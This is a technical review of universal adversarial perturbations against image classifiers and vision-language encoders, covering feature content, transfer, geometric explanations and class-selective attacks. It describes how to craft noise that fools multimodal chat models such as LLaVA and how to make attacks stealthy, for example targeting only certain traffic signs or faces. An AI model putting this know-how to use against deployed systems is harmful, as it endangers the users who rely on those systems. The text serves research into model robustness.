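A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The outline of a wing might be robust, since faint noise can't erase it. A slight regularity in feather texture might help a classifier just as much on normal photographs, but faint noise could remove it or add it to a picture of a truck.

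Park and colleagues measured how much of this information a perturbation holds by training a new classifier on randomly relabelled photographs, where it could learn only from the noise. The classifier reached 74.5% accuracy on real photographs when trained on image-specific noise, but at best 23.2% when trained on universal noise.

The gap was about as large when the researchers let each pixel value change by at most 8 steps instead of limiting the pattern's total length. The figures were 78.7% for image-specific noise and 26.5% for universal noise. On CIFAR-10, they were 64.3% and 23.3%.

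The decline with the number of images sharing a pattern is uneven:

| Images sharing a pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new classifier | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

(The last figure is below 23.2% probably because this series used one fixed training setup, while the main result is the best of several.)

Accuracy dropped as soon as two images shared a pattern, stayed roughly level up to eight, and dropped again by 16. The patterns became clearly recognisable only at about 64 images, when most of the information was already gone. Making the source images more similar barely helped. Accuracy was 23.9% when they all came from one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% when they came from a single subclass, such as one kind of terrier. Sharing the pattern seems to reduce accuracy much more than the variety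 of the images does.

The new classifier may have learned from small doses of robust features, such as a faint bird's head. To check, the researchers relabeled each photograph with the class after its own in a fixed order, so that its visible contents consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy with universal noise fell from 26.5% to 19.1% but stayed above guessing, so visible contents can't account for all of the signal.

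They also amplified the patterns and showed them to a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, which should rely mostly on robust features. This classifier didn't respond at any strength they tried, whereas an ordinary classifier responded more as the strength increased. They concluded that universal patterns work mainly through non-robust features, and that people can recognise some of these features. This conflicts with the common view that non-robust features are always meaningless to humans.

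### Transfer as a test of content

If a pattern contained the features of a sea lion, other classifiers should recognise them too. Park and colleagues tried their patterns on a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, and on a VGG-16. They counted only perturbed images that had fooled the original classifier. Universal noise produced the target less often than image-specific noise on both networks and for every class. Some later work, however, claims that universality helps transfer.

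Zhang and colleagues found very little transfer for their "sea lion" pattern. These are the targeted success rates, with COCO photographs as the source images:

| Pattern computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.61% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.02% | 62.06% | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.34% |
| VGG-16 | 0.03% | 0.02% | 82.90% | 13.69% | 0.01% |
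| VGG-19 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 44.53% | 75.61% | 0.01% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.63% | 1.05% | 70.20% |

A random guess among 1,000 labels would pick the target, sea lion, 0.1% of the time. When the patterns were applied to other classifiers, they rarely did much better than that, except between the two VGG networks, which have nearly the same design. Outside the VGG pair, they still changed between 35% and 60% of the labels.

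### What the word "features" can mean

Zhang and colleagues find features in universal patterns but not in image-specific noise, while Park and colleagues find far more useful information in image-specific noise than in universal patterns. This apparent contradiction comes largely from their different tests. Zhang and colleagues gave the classifier the noise by itself, while Park and colleagues left the noise on the photographs and trained a new classifier on many thousands of them. Image-specific noise can hold plenty of information that a classifier can read only when the noise is combined with its photograph.

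This exposes a weakness of score correlation. Faint noise without a photograph is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and because the network is nonlinear, its output for a photograph plus noise is not the sum of its outputs for each. A low correlation for isolated noise shows that the noise doesn't act independently, but the noise can still contain information about the target, and the 74.5% accuracy is strong evidence that it contains some.

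The wording of the claim also varies. The 2020 paper describes universal patterns both as being features and as containing them. A shorter workshop version, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), mostly says more cautiously that the patterns "behave like features". The cautious version fits the evidence best. On most photographs, a good universal pattern acts much like a picture of the target for the classifier it was computed on. The transfer results don't support the stronger claim that the pattern contains what makes a sea lion recognisable in general.

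Li and colleagues give another reason to be careful with the word "features". They point out that a classifier can also learn to associate a label with a meaningless trigger pattern, so being useful for classification doesn't make something a real property of an object. They built training images containing only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier, then trained new networks on them. The features were useful to networks that learned from labels, but much less useful to networks that learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. Li and colleagues therefore call them shortcuts that suit one kind of training. Their experiments used small images and did not involve universal patterns, so they don't settle what a universal pattern contains.

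All the networks in the 2020 and 2021 studies are also old and small by current standards. The five ImageNet classifiers date from 2012 to 2015, and Park and colleagues got most of their results from a ResNet-18 with ten labels.

### Patterns from CLIP encoders

No published work appears to have repeated the three-list test on a CLIP-type encoder, though it would be easy to adapt by comparing the embeddings of the photograph, the pattern and their sum. The nearest recent evidence comes from X-Transfer, for which Huang and colleagues repeated the substitution test in 2025 with untargeted patterns. Using 16 surrogate encoders, they computed one pattern on ImageNet photographs and another on COCO. The average success rates were 69.2% and 65.4%, so the choice of photographs again made only a small difference.

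Many of the untargeted patterns resemble buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering, and they become clearer as the pool of encoders grows. To find out where the buildings came from, the researchers made new patterns with four CLIP encoders trained further on captioned aerial and satellite images. These patterns looked like views from above whether the source images were ordinary photographs or satellite pictures. The content therefore seems to come from the encoders and their training data, and hardly at all from the source images.

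But CLIP doesn't recognize the building-like patterns as buildings. It gives photographs carrying them labels such as "cheese factory" and "ray". So a person who judges a pattern by its appearance can be quite wrong about its effect on the model. Park and colleagues' tests with squares provide better evidence, because they compared appearance with measured success. Huang and colleagues note that targeted patterns generally match human perception, but they did not make that kind of comparison for their own patterns.

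Newer results also show better transfer between models. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* computed a "hen" pattern on a single CLIP encoder and tested it on seven families of ImageNet classifiers, none of which were used to compute it. The source images excluded all of ImageNet's thousand classes. The pattern produced the target on 69.7% of images on average, ranging from 40.8% on Swin, a transformer design, to 85.1% on MobileNet. Three rival methods that used the same kind of CLIP surrogate averaged between 9.4% and 28.2% on the same classifiers.

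The larger budget (32 steps instead of 10) and the random rotations, shifts and patches account for part of the improvement over 2020. Even so, targeted universal patterns clearly do not always have near-zero transfer. The hen pattern must contain something that many separately trained classifiers associate with hens, including classifiers trained on labels rather than captions. The attack is much weaker at 16 steps, so it is less certain how much of this a pattern can hold at a budget few people would notice.

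## Why does the same noise move so many images the same way?

The simplest explanation starts from a linear encoder, in which every number in the embedding is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If a matrix $W$ holds the weights, the encoder is $f(x)=Wx$, and adding a perturbation gives

$$f(x+\delta)=W(x+\delta)=f(x)+W\delta .$$

The term $W\delta$ does not contain $x$, so the perturbation shifts every image's embedding by the same vector. The attacker only has to find a pattern whose shift points toward the target.

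### How long the shift has to be

Suppose the source embedding $a$ and the target embedding $b$ both have length 1, and their similarity is $c=a\cdot b$. The noise adds a shift of length $s$ in the direction of $b$, so the new embedding is $a+sb$. Its length is $\sqrt{1+2sc+s^2}$, which gives

$$\text{similarity to target}=\frac{c+s}{\sqrt{1+2sc+s^2}},\qquad \text{similarity to source}=\frac{1+sc}{\sqrt{1+2sc+s^2}} .$$

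For a source and target that have nothing in common, $c=0$:

| Length of the shift, $s$ | Similarity to the target | Similarity to the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The two fractions have the same denominator, and the target's numerator minus the source's is $(s-1)(1-c)$. The target's fraction is therefore larger once $s$ exceeds 1, which means the shift is longer than the source embedding. This threshold does not depend on how similar the two pictures were originally.

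Faint noise can produce a long shift because its effects add up over many pixels. With a budget of ε, the furthest a pattern can move the embedding along $b$ is

$$\varepsilon\sum_j\big|(W^{\top}b)_j\big| ,$$

which the attacker achieves by moving every colour value the full ε in the direction its weight favours. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. If all the weights had the same size, an image with 196,608 colour values would typically move only 1/443 as far, since 443 is the square root of 196,608.

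### What real encoders must have in common across images

Real encoders are not linear. Many set negative values to zero between layers, and transformers mix information from different patches in proportions that depend on the picture. For small perturbations, however, a linear approximation holds near each image:

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta .$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each entry of the embedding changes with each pixel value. It equals $W$ for every image in a linear encoder but varies from image to image in a real one, so a pattern that moves the street image toward "cat" might move the plate of food in a different direction.

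For a target direction $b$, the most effective direction of noise for image $x$ is the gradient $J(x)^{\top}b$. A universal pattern needs these gradients to have something in common, but they don't have to be nearly parallel. If $m$ gradients have equal length and every pair has cosine similarity ρ, the cosine between their average and any one of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}} .$$

With 10,000 images and unrelated gradients (ρ = 0), the cosine similarity between the average gradient and a single image's gradient is 0.01, so the average is almost useless for any one image. With ρ = 0.04, the similarity is 0.20. A step along the average then does a fifth as much as an equally long step along the image's own gradient, and adding more images barely reduces this. One pattern can therefore work on thousands of images even when the overlap between any two images' gradients is too weak to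 matter for that pair.

### Normals and curved boundaries

In the 2016 study that discovered universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also looked for directions shared across images. For many images on CaffeNet, they collected the direction of the shortest path to the boundary of the image's label region, which is perpendicular to that boundary. Most of these directions lie close to a subspace with few dimensions. A random combination of the 100 strongest shared directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for a computed universal pattern.

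*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into two theorems. One assumes that the boundary near each image is flat. If every image is at distance 1 from the boundary and the normals to the boundary lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, some pattern of length on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ changes most labels. Random noise needs a length on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. In a linear classifier with $L$ labels, the normals span at most $L-1$ dimensions. With ImageNet's thousand labels and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the pattern therefore needs a length of about 32 and random noise about 388, ignoring constant factors.

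The flat model has two weaknesses. First, it allows the attacker to subtract the pattern from some images instead of adding it. This matters in a linear classifier with two equally common labels, where one fixed pattern can change the labels of only half the images. Second, the normals of deep networks usually span more dimensions than there are labels, so the theorem allows much larger perturbations than attackers need.

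The other theorem therefore takes curvature into account. If you stand one metre from a flat wall and walk parallel to it, you never reach it. If the wall bends around you in a circle with a radius of 5 metres, the same straight walk hits it after 3 metres, and with a radius of 50 metres, after about 10. A decision boundary that bends around an image in this way has positive curvature. The theorem shows that if the boundary bends around most images along the same few directions, a small pattern made from those directions will change most labels.

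To test this, the researchers measured curvature around 100 images on LeNet, a small classifier for CIFAR-10, and drew random vectors from the most curved shared directions. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length random noise needs. The 2016 procedure did about as well but required at least 2,000 images. Vectors drawn from the subspace of normals did worse. Strongly curved directions were rare, and two different networks shared some of them, which helps explain why the noise transfers between networks. A later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), reports that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in this shared curved subspace, but notes that in classifiers generally, curved boundaries are not easier to attack.

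### Patterns computed from the Jacobian

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, worked from the linear approximation and ignored the boundary. They chose a hidden layer and looked for the pattern that changes its output most, summed over a batch of images:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_j\lVert J(x_j)\,\delta\rVert_q^q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|=10 ,$$

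where $J$ is the Jacobian of that layer and a larger $q$ gives more weight to the entries that change most. The solution is a generalised singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked into one matrix. For one layer and 64 images, that matrix would take up about 30 terabytes. The method never stores it. It repeatedly multiplies a trial pattern by the matrix and its transpose, which strengthens whatever the layer amplifies most.

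With 64 images and a budget of 10 steps, the best patterns changed 60% of labels on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet50. On VGG-19, 16 images were enough to change 56%. In the researchers' own test, the 2016 procedure reached only about 20% with 128 images. A pattern learned from 16 images could hardly work on so many others unless their Jacobians amplified many of the same directions. The VGG-19 pattern also changed more labels on VGG-16 and ResNet50 than the patterns made for those networks. The researchers suggest that the edge-like noise disrupts edge detection in the early layers of all three networks. A follow-up, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), also limits how many pixels may change.

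These patterns are untargeted because the objective measures only how far the layer's output moves. It would be satisfied if the street moved one way and the plate of food the other. A targeted version would add up the movement toward $b$ instead:

$$\sum_j b\cdot J(x_j)\,\delta=\delta\cdot\sum_j J(x_j)^{\top}b .$$

The best pattern for this sum within the budget is ε times the sign of the average gradient. The usual targeted loop takes its first step in this direction when it starts from zeros. Later steps recompute the gradients because the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the pattern grows.

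### The directions a classifier uses

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) adapted the curvature analysis to one class at a time. For the class "frog", they took CIFAR-10 images from the other classes, pushed each one to its boundary with "frog", and found the directions in which those boundaries curved most on average. Adding one such direction, a mild diamond-shaped striping, to a picture of a deer made the classifier label it a frog. The same direction raised the frog score of almost any image. They found similar directions for the other classes, which also explains why certain labels dominate in untargeted attacks.

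They also plotted the frog score against the amount of striping, with one curve per image. The curves had nearly the same shape but started at different heights. If $u$ is the amount of the direction in an image and $v$ is the rest of the image, the score is approximately

$$F_{\text{frog}}(x)\approx G(u)+H(v) .$$

Suppose the striping adds 6 points to the frog score and leaves the other scores alone. A deer picture that scored 2 for "frog" and 7 for "deer" is now read as a frog, because its frog score rises to 8. A deer picture that scored −1 and 9 is still read as a deer, because its frog score rises by the same 6 points but only reaches 5.

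This resembles the linear case, except that adding and subtracting the striping both usually raise the frog score. In a linear model, subtracting it would lower the score by as much as adding it raises the score. The researchers suggest that these networks differ partly because classifiers have to ignore reversals of contrast, since a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds. So the separate contributions roughly add up, even though each one is nonlinear.

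Jetley and colleagues argue that classifiers use these directions to recognise ordinary pictures. In many cases, the networks remained accurate on images reduced to a small number of the most curved directions, while the flattest directions contributed little. Standard attacks, including the 2016 universal one, had most of their strength in the same curved directions. Removing those directions should therefore reduce both accuracy and vulnerability. When the researchers shrank images to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and the share of labels changed by image-specific noise made for the original network fell from 100% to 41.65%. Making the noise ten times stronger, though still small compared with the images, raised that share to 88.30%.

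Their results also raise doubts about curvature as a separate cause. The boundaries of many of these networks consist of flat pieces, so any measured curvature is that of a smoothed approximation. Ranking directions by how often they appeared in image-specific perturbations, without measuring curvature, gave much the same accuracy results. Curved directions may simply be the ones in which the scores change fastest. However, the LeNet experiment found that curved directions changed more labels than boundary normals did. The two studies measured different outcomes, so the disagreement remains open.

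### Fine detail

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz et al., 2021) attributes the effect to spatial frequency. Sharp edges and fine textures are high-frequency, while smooth areas and gradual shading are low-frequency. Photographs are mostly low-frequency and universal patterns are mostly high-frequency, so a network that is more sensitive to high frequencies will tend to classify the image by the pattern instead of the photograph.

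One test combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. At one filter setting, VGG-19 correctly labelled 16.07% of images from their low frequencies alone and 23.13% from their high frequencies alone. When the two came from different photographs, its label matched the photograph that supplied the low frequencies only 0.87% of the time and the one that supplied the high frequencies 15.95% of the time. To people, the combined picture looks more like the photograph that supplied the low frequencies.

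Forcing a universal pattern to be smooth made it much less effective, but removing its low frequencies lowered the fooling rate on VGG-19 only from 94.4% to 90.1%. In a targeted attack with the label "red panda", the success rate was about 40% on the most resistant classes of photograph, which had repetitive detail such as peacock feathers, and 100% on the least resistant, which had plain surfaces such as white washbasins. The paper also reports cosines of 0.68 to 0.77 between rankings of the thousand classes by attack success, frequency content and a related measure. These figures may mean little, because two unrelated rankings of a thousand items have a cosine of about 0.75 unless their averages are subtracted first.

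Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because random noise also has plenty of high-frequency content and hardly changes any labels. Zhang and colleagues tracked random noise and the universal pattern through VGG-19's layers. The influence of random noise peaked at an early layer and then faded. But after the first few layers, the output for a photograph carrying the universal pattern resembled the output for the pattern alone, with a similarity of about 0.75. High frequencies help the noise compete with the photograph, but they don't determine whether its effect lasts or which label it favours.

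### Theory since 2023

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, an idealised form of gradient descent leads to two-layer networks that a single perturbation can fool on many inputs. Only the perturbation's sign depends on the input. The same perturbation works on every network that training could produce, and making the network wider does not prevent this. In this setting, the weakness comes from the training method and the data, and it arises even when a robust network exists.

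Another possible explanation is neural collapse, the tendency of classifiers trained for a long time to cluster their internal representations of each class around the class average. If the representations of a class nearly coincide, one shift can move them together. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes an attack, FG-UAP, based on neural collapse. The explanation applies most easily to classifiers trained on labels, but it is less clear how far it applies to CLIP, which learns from captions.

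Two papers from 2025 start from superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one also activates others slightly. One of them, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describes how an attacker could use this. Suppose 100 minor features each have a cosine of 0.05 with a target feature. Activating all of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the target, although each contributes only 0.005. The unwanted activation can then grow from layer to layer.

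*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in synthetic settings where the overlaps between features could be controlled. The perturbations found by a standard gradient attack matched those predicted from the geometry of the features. Models trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. This explanation fits universal attacks because the overlaps are part of the model and don't change from image to image. It is harder to tell whether such overlaps explain the patterns that work on large image encoders, because nobody controls or fully knows the features in those models.

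### Inside transformer encoders

In a transformer encoder, each image patch has a query, a key and a value vector at every attention layer. The queries and keys determine how much each patch takes from the others, and the values hold the content it takes. In *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) computed universal patterns that disrupt one of these components at a time, with a budget of 16 steps. They counted an attack as successful if the chat model's answer was no longer similar enough to its original answer.

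| What the pattern disrupts | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, middle layers | 88.3% | 67.5% | 80.2% |
| Queries, middle layers | 35.8% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Keys, middle layers | 48.0% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Values, middle layers | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Values, all layers | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

Disrupting the middle-layer values worked best on all three models. The researchers conclude that the weakness is concentrated in those values, which fits the LLaVA-1.5 results well. On the other two models, however, disrupting the middle-layer queries or keys worked nearly as well, so the weakness is much less concentrated in the values.

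Attacking all layers at once did worse, probably because the resistant layers used up part of the noise budget and left less for the vulnerable ones. The results also show that attacking the final embedding is not always best. In the main test on LLaVA-1.5, a universal pattern that pushed the final embeddings away from their original positions succeeded on 26.9% of images, compared with 96.1% for one that disrupted the middle-layer values.

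The noise made the value vectors of different photographs increasingly alike. In one late layer of the CLIP encoder, the same dimensions were high and the same ones were low, whatever the photograph showed. The noise was optimized only to move each image away from its original values, yet it moved the images to nearly the same state. That state was not a meaningful target, and the two LLaVA models often responded with repetitive or meaningless phrases.

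An attacker could pull the values toward those of a target image instead of disrupting them. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) proposes adding this to CroPA, an attack designed to keep working when the user changes the prompt. An image-agnostic attack would need one pattern that produces the target's values in many different photographs, which is a stricter requirement than disrupting their original values.

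### From a common direction to a chosen one

An explanation of why some direction affects most images does not necessarily explain why an attacker can choose where they go.

| Explanation | What it explains | Does it cover a freely chosen target? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear shift | Identical movement of every embedding | Yes, if the budget allows a long enough shift, but real encoders are only roughly linear |
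| Shared normals and curvature | Small patterns that change most labels | No, images only have to leave their current label |
| Singular vectors of the Jacobian | Large changes inside a layer | No, the direction of the change is left open |
| Class directions | Movement of most images toward one class | Yes, for the classes the network was trained on |
| High frequencies | Faint noise that outweighs a photograph | No |
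| Superposition | Many small activations that add up | In principle, for any feature the model represents |
| Middle-layer values | Where disruption spreads to the language model | No |

The evidence is indirect when the target is a phrase or a picture. Huang and colleagues succeeded with ten phrases on many CLIP-type encoders, and Lu and colleagues used 100 target photographs, so the gradients toward many targets must overlap across images, though the overlap may be larger for some targets than for others. Under the linear formula, the same budget can also move embeddings further in some directions than in others, which would fit the large differences between targets such as "golf ball" and "broccoli".

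To test directly whether shared gradients are the main cause, one could compute the gradient toward each of several targets for several hundred photographs and measure the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients. If they are the main cause, targets with higher averages should be easier to reach with a single pattern. Repeating the measurement on different encoders would show whether several models also share the same direction, as transfer requires.

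## How much does the attacked image still matter?

Overlapping gradients explain why one pattern can work on many photographs, but it still fails on others. An attack can be independent of the image in three ways. The attacker may compute the pattern without using the photograph it will be added to. The pattern may be equally likely to succeed on every photograph. Or the model's output may contain no information about the original photograph.

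### Computing without the image

A universal pattern that works on unseen images was computed without them, but it may still work better on some images than on others, and an image's original content may still affect how the model reads it. This is true even in a linear encoder, where the noise shifts every embedding by the same amount.

Suppose a photograph's embedding has similarity $m$ to its own label and $c$ to the target label, and the two labels have similarity $q$ to each other. All three embeddings have length 1. If the noise adds a shift of length $s$ toward the target, the target becomes the closest of the two labels when

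$$s>\frac{m-c}{1-q}.$$

Here are two photographs of streets, one typical and one unclear, with a shift of 0.75 toward "cat". The similarity between the two labels is 0.2.

| Photograph | Similarity to "street" | Similarity to "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical street, no noise | 0.90 | 0.10 | Street |
| Typical street, with noise | 0.80 | 0.65 | Street |
| Unclear street, no noise | 0.50 | 0.10 | Street |
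| Unclear street, with noise | 0.50 | 0.65 | Cat |

The typical photograph would need a shift of 1, while the unclear one needs only 0.5. Even where the attack works, the new embedding still has a similarity of 0.82 to the original. A classifier outputs only "cat", but a chat model could mention both the cat and the street.

Real models behave in both of these ways. VGG-19 still recognised a pineapple under the "sea lion" pattern, and when the shark noise was added to an image of a skyline, BLIP2 described a shark flying over a city. AnyAttack's decoder never receives the source image, yet its noise rarely worked on GPT-4o.

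### Noise tailored to each image

The strongest evidence against image-agnostic attacks is in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, from May 2026. Its method trains a generator network $G$ that takes in a photograph $x$ and outputs noise for that photograph. The attacker picks a "threat image" $x_t$ as the target and trains the generator to minimise

$$2\,\lVert E(x+G(x))-E(x_t)\rVert+\lVert G(x)\rVert ,$$

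where $E$ is the encoder under attack, whose weights stay fixed. The first term brings the perturbed photograph's embedding close to the threat image's, and the second keeps the noise faint. To test the attack, the researchers trained classification heads on the encoder and counted a success when a head gave the perturbed photograph the same label as the threat image.

They then replaced the generator with a single pattern, optimised directly, and left the other settings unchanged. The attacker's practice images came from ANIMALS10, a set of animal photographs in ten classes. These are the targeted success rates of the fixed pattern on three datasets:

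| Training method of the encoder | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | ANIMALS10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 1.30% | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| NNCLR | 45.23% | 95.20% | 0.00% |
| ReSSL | 2.08% | 80.24% | 0.22% |
| SimCLR | 89.29% | 93.79% | 22.92% |
| SupCon | 88.07% | 71.75% | 1.71% |
| SwAV | 15.25% | 91.52% | 36.45% |
| VibCreg | 3.34% | 99.88% | 2.64% |
| Average | 34.94% | 76.08% | 9.13% |

With the generator, the average was above 99.9% on all three datasets. The researchers conclude that a targeted attack needs noise customised to each image, because images vary too much to share one pattern.

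The table doesn't fit that explanation well. The fixed pattern did worst on ANIMALS10, the dataset its practice images came from, and best on STL10. If variety among images were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite.

Many of the rates are also too low to be explained by a pattern that had little effect. About 10.2% of the photographs in CIFAR-10, 10.0% in STL10 and 6.5% in ANIMALS10 really belonged to the target class, since the heads were right that often when the generator sent every photograph to the target label. A good classifier would output the target about that often without any noise, so a pattern too generic to affect the photographs would have left the rate near that level. In nine of the 21 tests, the fixed pattern's rate was below 3.4%, so it must have moved even photographs of the target class out of that class. The pattern probably had a strong effect but moved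 the embeddings to the wrong place.

The generator failed similarly when the researchers switched to cosine distance for comparing embeddings. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 0% for two of six encoders. For NNCLR, it stayed at 100% on CIFAR-10 but fell to 0% on STL10. The generator tailored its noise to each image, so an unsuitable objective is enough to cause such failures even without a shared noise pattern.

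The two versions compared also differ in how they make the noise, since one trains a network and the other adjusts pixel values directly. Settings that suit a network's weights may not suit pixels. Poursaeed and colleagues used generator networks for both kinds of noise and found a gap of 37 points, which is smaller than the gap on two of the three datasets here.

All seven encoders in the table are ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers also attacked a CLIP encoder, but only with the generator. Huang and colleagues aimed fixed patterns at phrases instead of a picture, and these succeeded on nearly all CIFAR-10 images with CLIP-type encoders that were not used to compute them. Tailoring the noise to each image clearly makes targeted attacks more reliable, but the evidence does not show that it is necessary.

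The generator's success also depends on the kind of images it was trained on. When the researchers trained it on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on an average of 60.8% of ANIMALS10 photographs across ten encoders, compared with 97.7% when they trained it on ANIMALS10. They do not report the effect of adding one photograph's noise to another, which would show how much the noise is tailored to each photograph.

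### Patterns that affect only chosen classes

An attacker may want a pattern that works only on certain images. If a model reads every traffic sign as "turn left", someone will notice, but a pattern that affects only "turn right" signs could go undetected. Three attacks restrict a fixed pattern in this way, each with a budget of 15 steps in its main ImageNet tests.

*CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) describes an untargeted version. Half of each training batch comes from the classes under attack and half from other classes. On images from the attacked classes, the loss falls until some other label overtakes the original one, while on the rest it rewards keeping the original label. A pattern against three kinds of aircraft lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on them from 86.0% to 7.3%, and its accuracy on all other ImageNet classes from 78.3% to 62.2%. Restricting the attack to chosen classes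 doesn't always work. On VGG-16, a pattern against "space objects" lowered accuracy by 20.0 points on those classes and by 18.5 points on the others.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also chose where the images should go. Their pattern sends one source class to one target class, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{others}},$$

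where the second term again protects the remaining classes. On ImageNet, about 75% of source-class photographs went to the target, along with about 16% of all others.

The weight α controls the trade-off. In a test on ResNet-50, raising it from 1 to 2 cut the share of other photographs classified as the target from 21.4% to 9.0%, while the success rate on the source class fell only from 94% to 90%. At a weight of 10, the attack stopped working.

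Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019), in *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, had already tried the same task with a different optimisation procedure. On VGG-16, an average of 80.6% of source-class photographs were classified as the target, but so were 29.9% of photographs from other classes. On a face-recognition model, their patterns made the model identify one person as another in 81.6% of photographs and affected only 1.9% of photographs of other people. The researchers suggest this is because faces fill most of each picture, so backgrounds influence the noise less. Benz and colleagues had similar success with traffic signs, which also vary little within a class. In the best case, the pattern worked on every sign in the source class and on less than 2% of other signs.

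A fixed pattern can be selective because photographs of the same class already have something in common in the model's scores. Suppose a pattern lowers the score for "lion" by 3 and raises the score for "orangutan" by 3, whatever the photograph:

| Photograph | Lion | Orangutan | Bus | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion, no noise | 8 | 4 | 1 | Lion |
| Lion, with noise | 5 | 7 | 1 | Orangutan |
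| Bus, no noise | 1 | 1 | 8 | Bus |
| Bus, with noise | −2 | 4 | 8 | Bus |

The noise changes the scores of both photographs by the same amounts, but only the lion gets a new label. A less obvious bus, with a score of 6 for "bus" and 4 for "orangutan", would also get the label "orangutan". Real networks are nonlinear, so the same noise can change the scores of different classes by different amounts.

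The attacker computes a fixed pattern before seeing the photograph. The attacker can therefore exploit features that photographs of a class share, but not those that distinguish one photograph of a lion from another.

These experiments also show that noise learned from a narrow set of images affects most others unless the attacker works to prevent it. When Benz and colleagues removed the term that protects the other classes, the model classified nearly all source-class photographs as the target, along with 74.5% of the other photographs on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10. In the untargeted case, Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern from only five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by 63.2 points on those five classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95.

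### Which photographs resist

Images of some classes need a larger pattern than others before the model reads them as the target. Akhtar and colleagues tested every pairing of five kinds of vehicle on the classifier MobileNet-V2. For each pairing, they set no limit on the pattern's size and let it grow until it worked on 95% of the practice photographs of the source class, then measured its length. On average over four targets, school buses needed a pattern 1.7 times as long as airships did. This is equivalent to a typical change of about 17 steps per pixel value for school buses and 10 for airships.

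The direction of the change also mattered. Turning school buses into space shuttles took a noise pattern of length about 7,450, while turning space shuttles into school buses took about 4,680. The distance between the two classes is the same both ways, so it can't explain this difference. The researchers suggest that airships occupy a compact region, so they move together, while school buses are spread over a wide, flat one. This is only a hypothesis, based on one network and five classes.

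Individual photographs also differ in how easily they can be attacked. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) studied 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. For 9,615 of them, random noise or a change in contrast, within a large budget of 38 steps, changed the label on at least one classifier. Attacks on these "fragile" photographs were much more likely to transfer between models than attacks on the rest. Even between random samples of 1,000 photographs, the transfer success rate could differ by up to 12.5%, so success rates measured on small sets can depend noticeably on which images the researchers picked.

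Ozbulak and colleagues used image-specific noise and counted any wrong label as a success, so their results apply only indirectly to universal targeted patterns. But the results fit the formula for the linear encoder, in which a photograph that only narrowly gets its own label needs a smaller push. The "red panda" pattern described earlier worked less well on photographs with repetitive detail than on plain ones, which suggests that texture also matters. The two explanations are compatible, because strong texture may keep the score of a photograph's own label high even under the noise. No published study seems to have tested whether a clear lead for an individual photograph's original label predicts resistance to a universal targeted pattern.

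### Noise that works across views of one image

An attacker can make noise work on many views of one photograph instead of using many photographs. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) calls this self-universality and reports that it helps noise transfer to other models.

The researchers started with two ways of computing image-specific noise. One was a basic gradient method. The other randomly resized and padded the image in each round, smoothed the gradients and used momentum, and earlier work had shown that its noise transfers better to other models. They added the noise computed for each photograph to all the other photographs and counted how many the surrogate then classified as the target. The noise that transfers better between models also worked on more of the other photographs.

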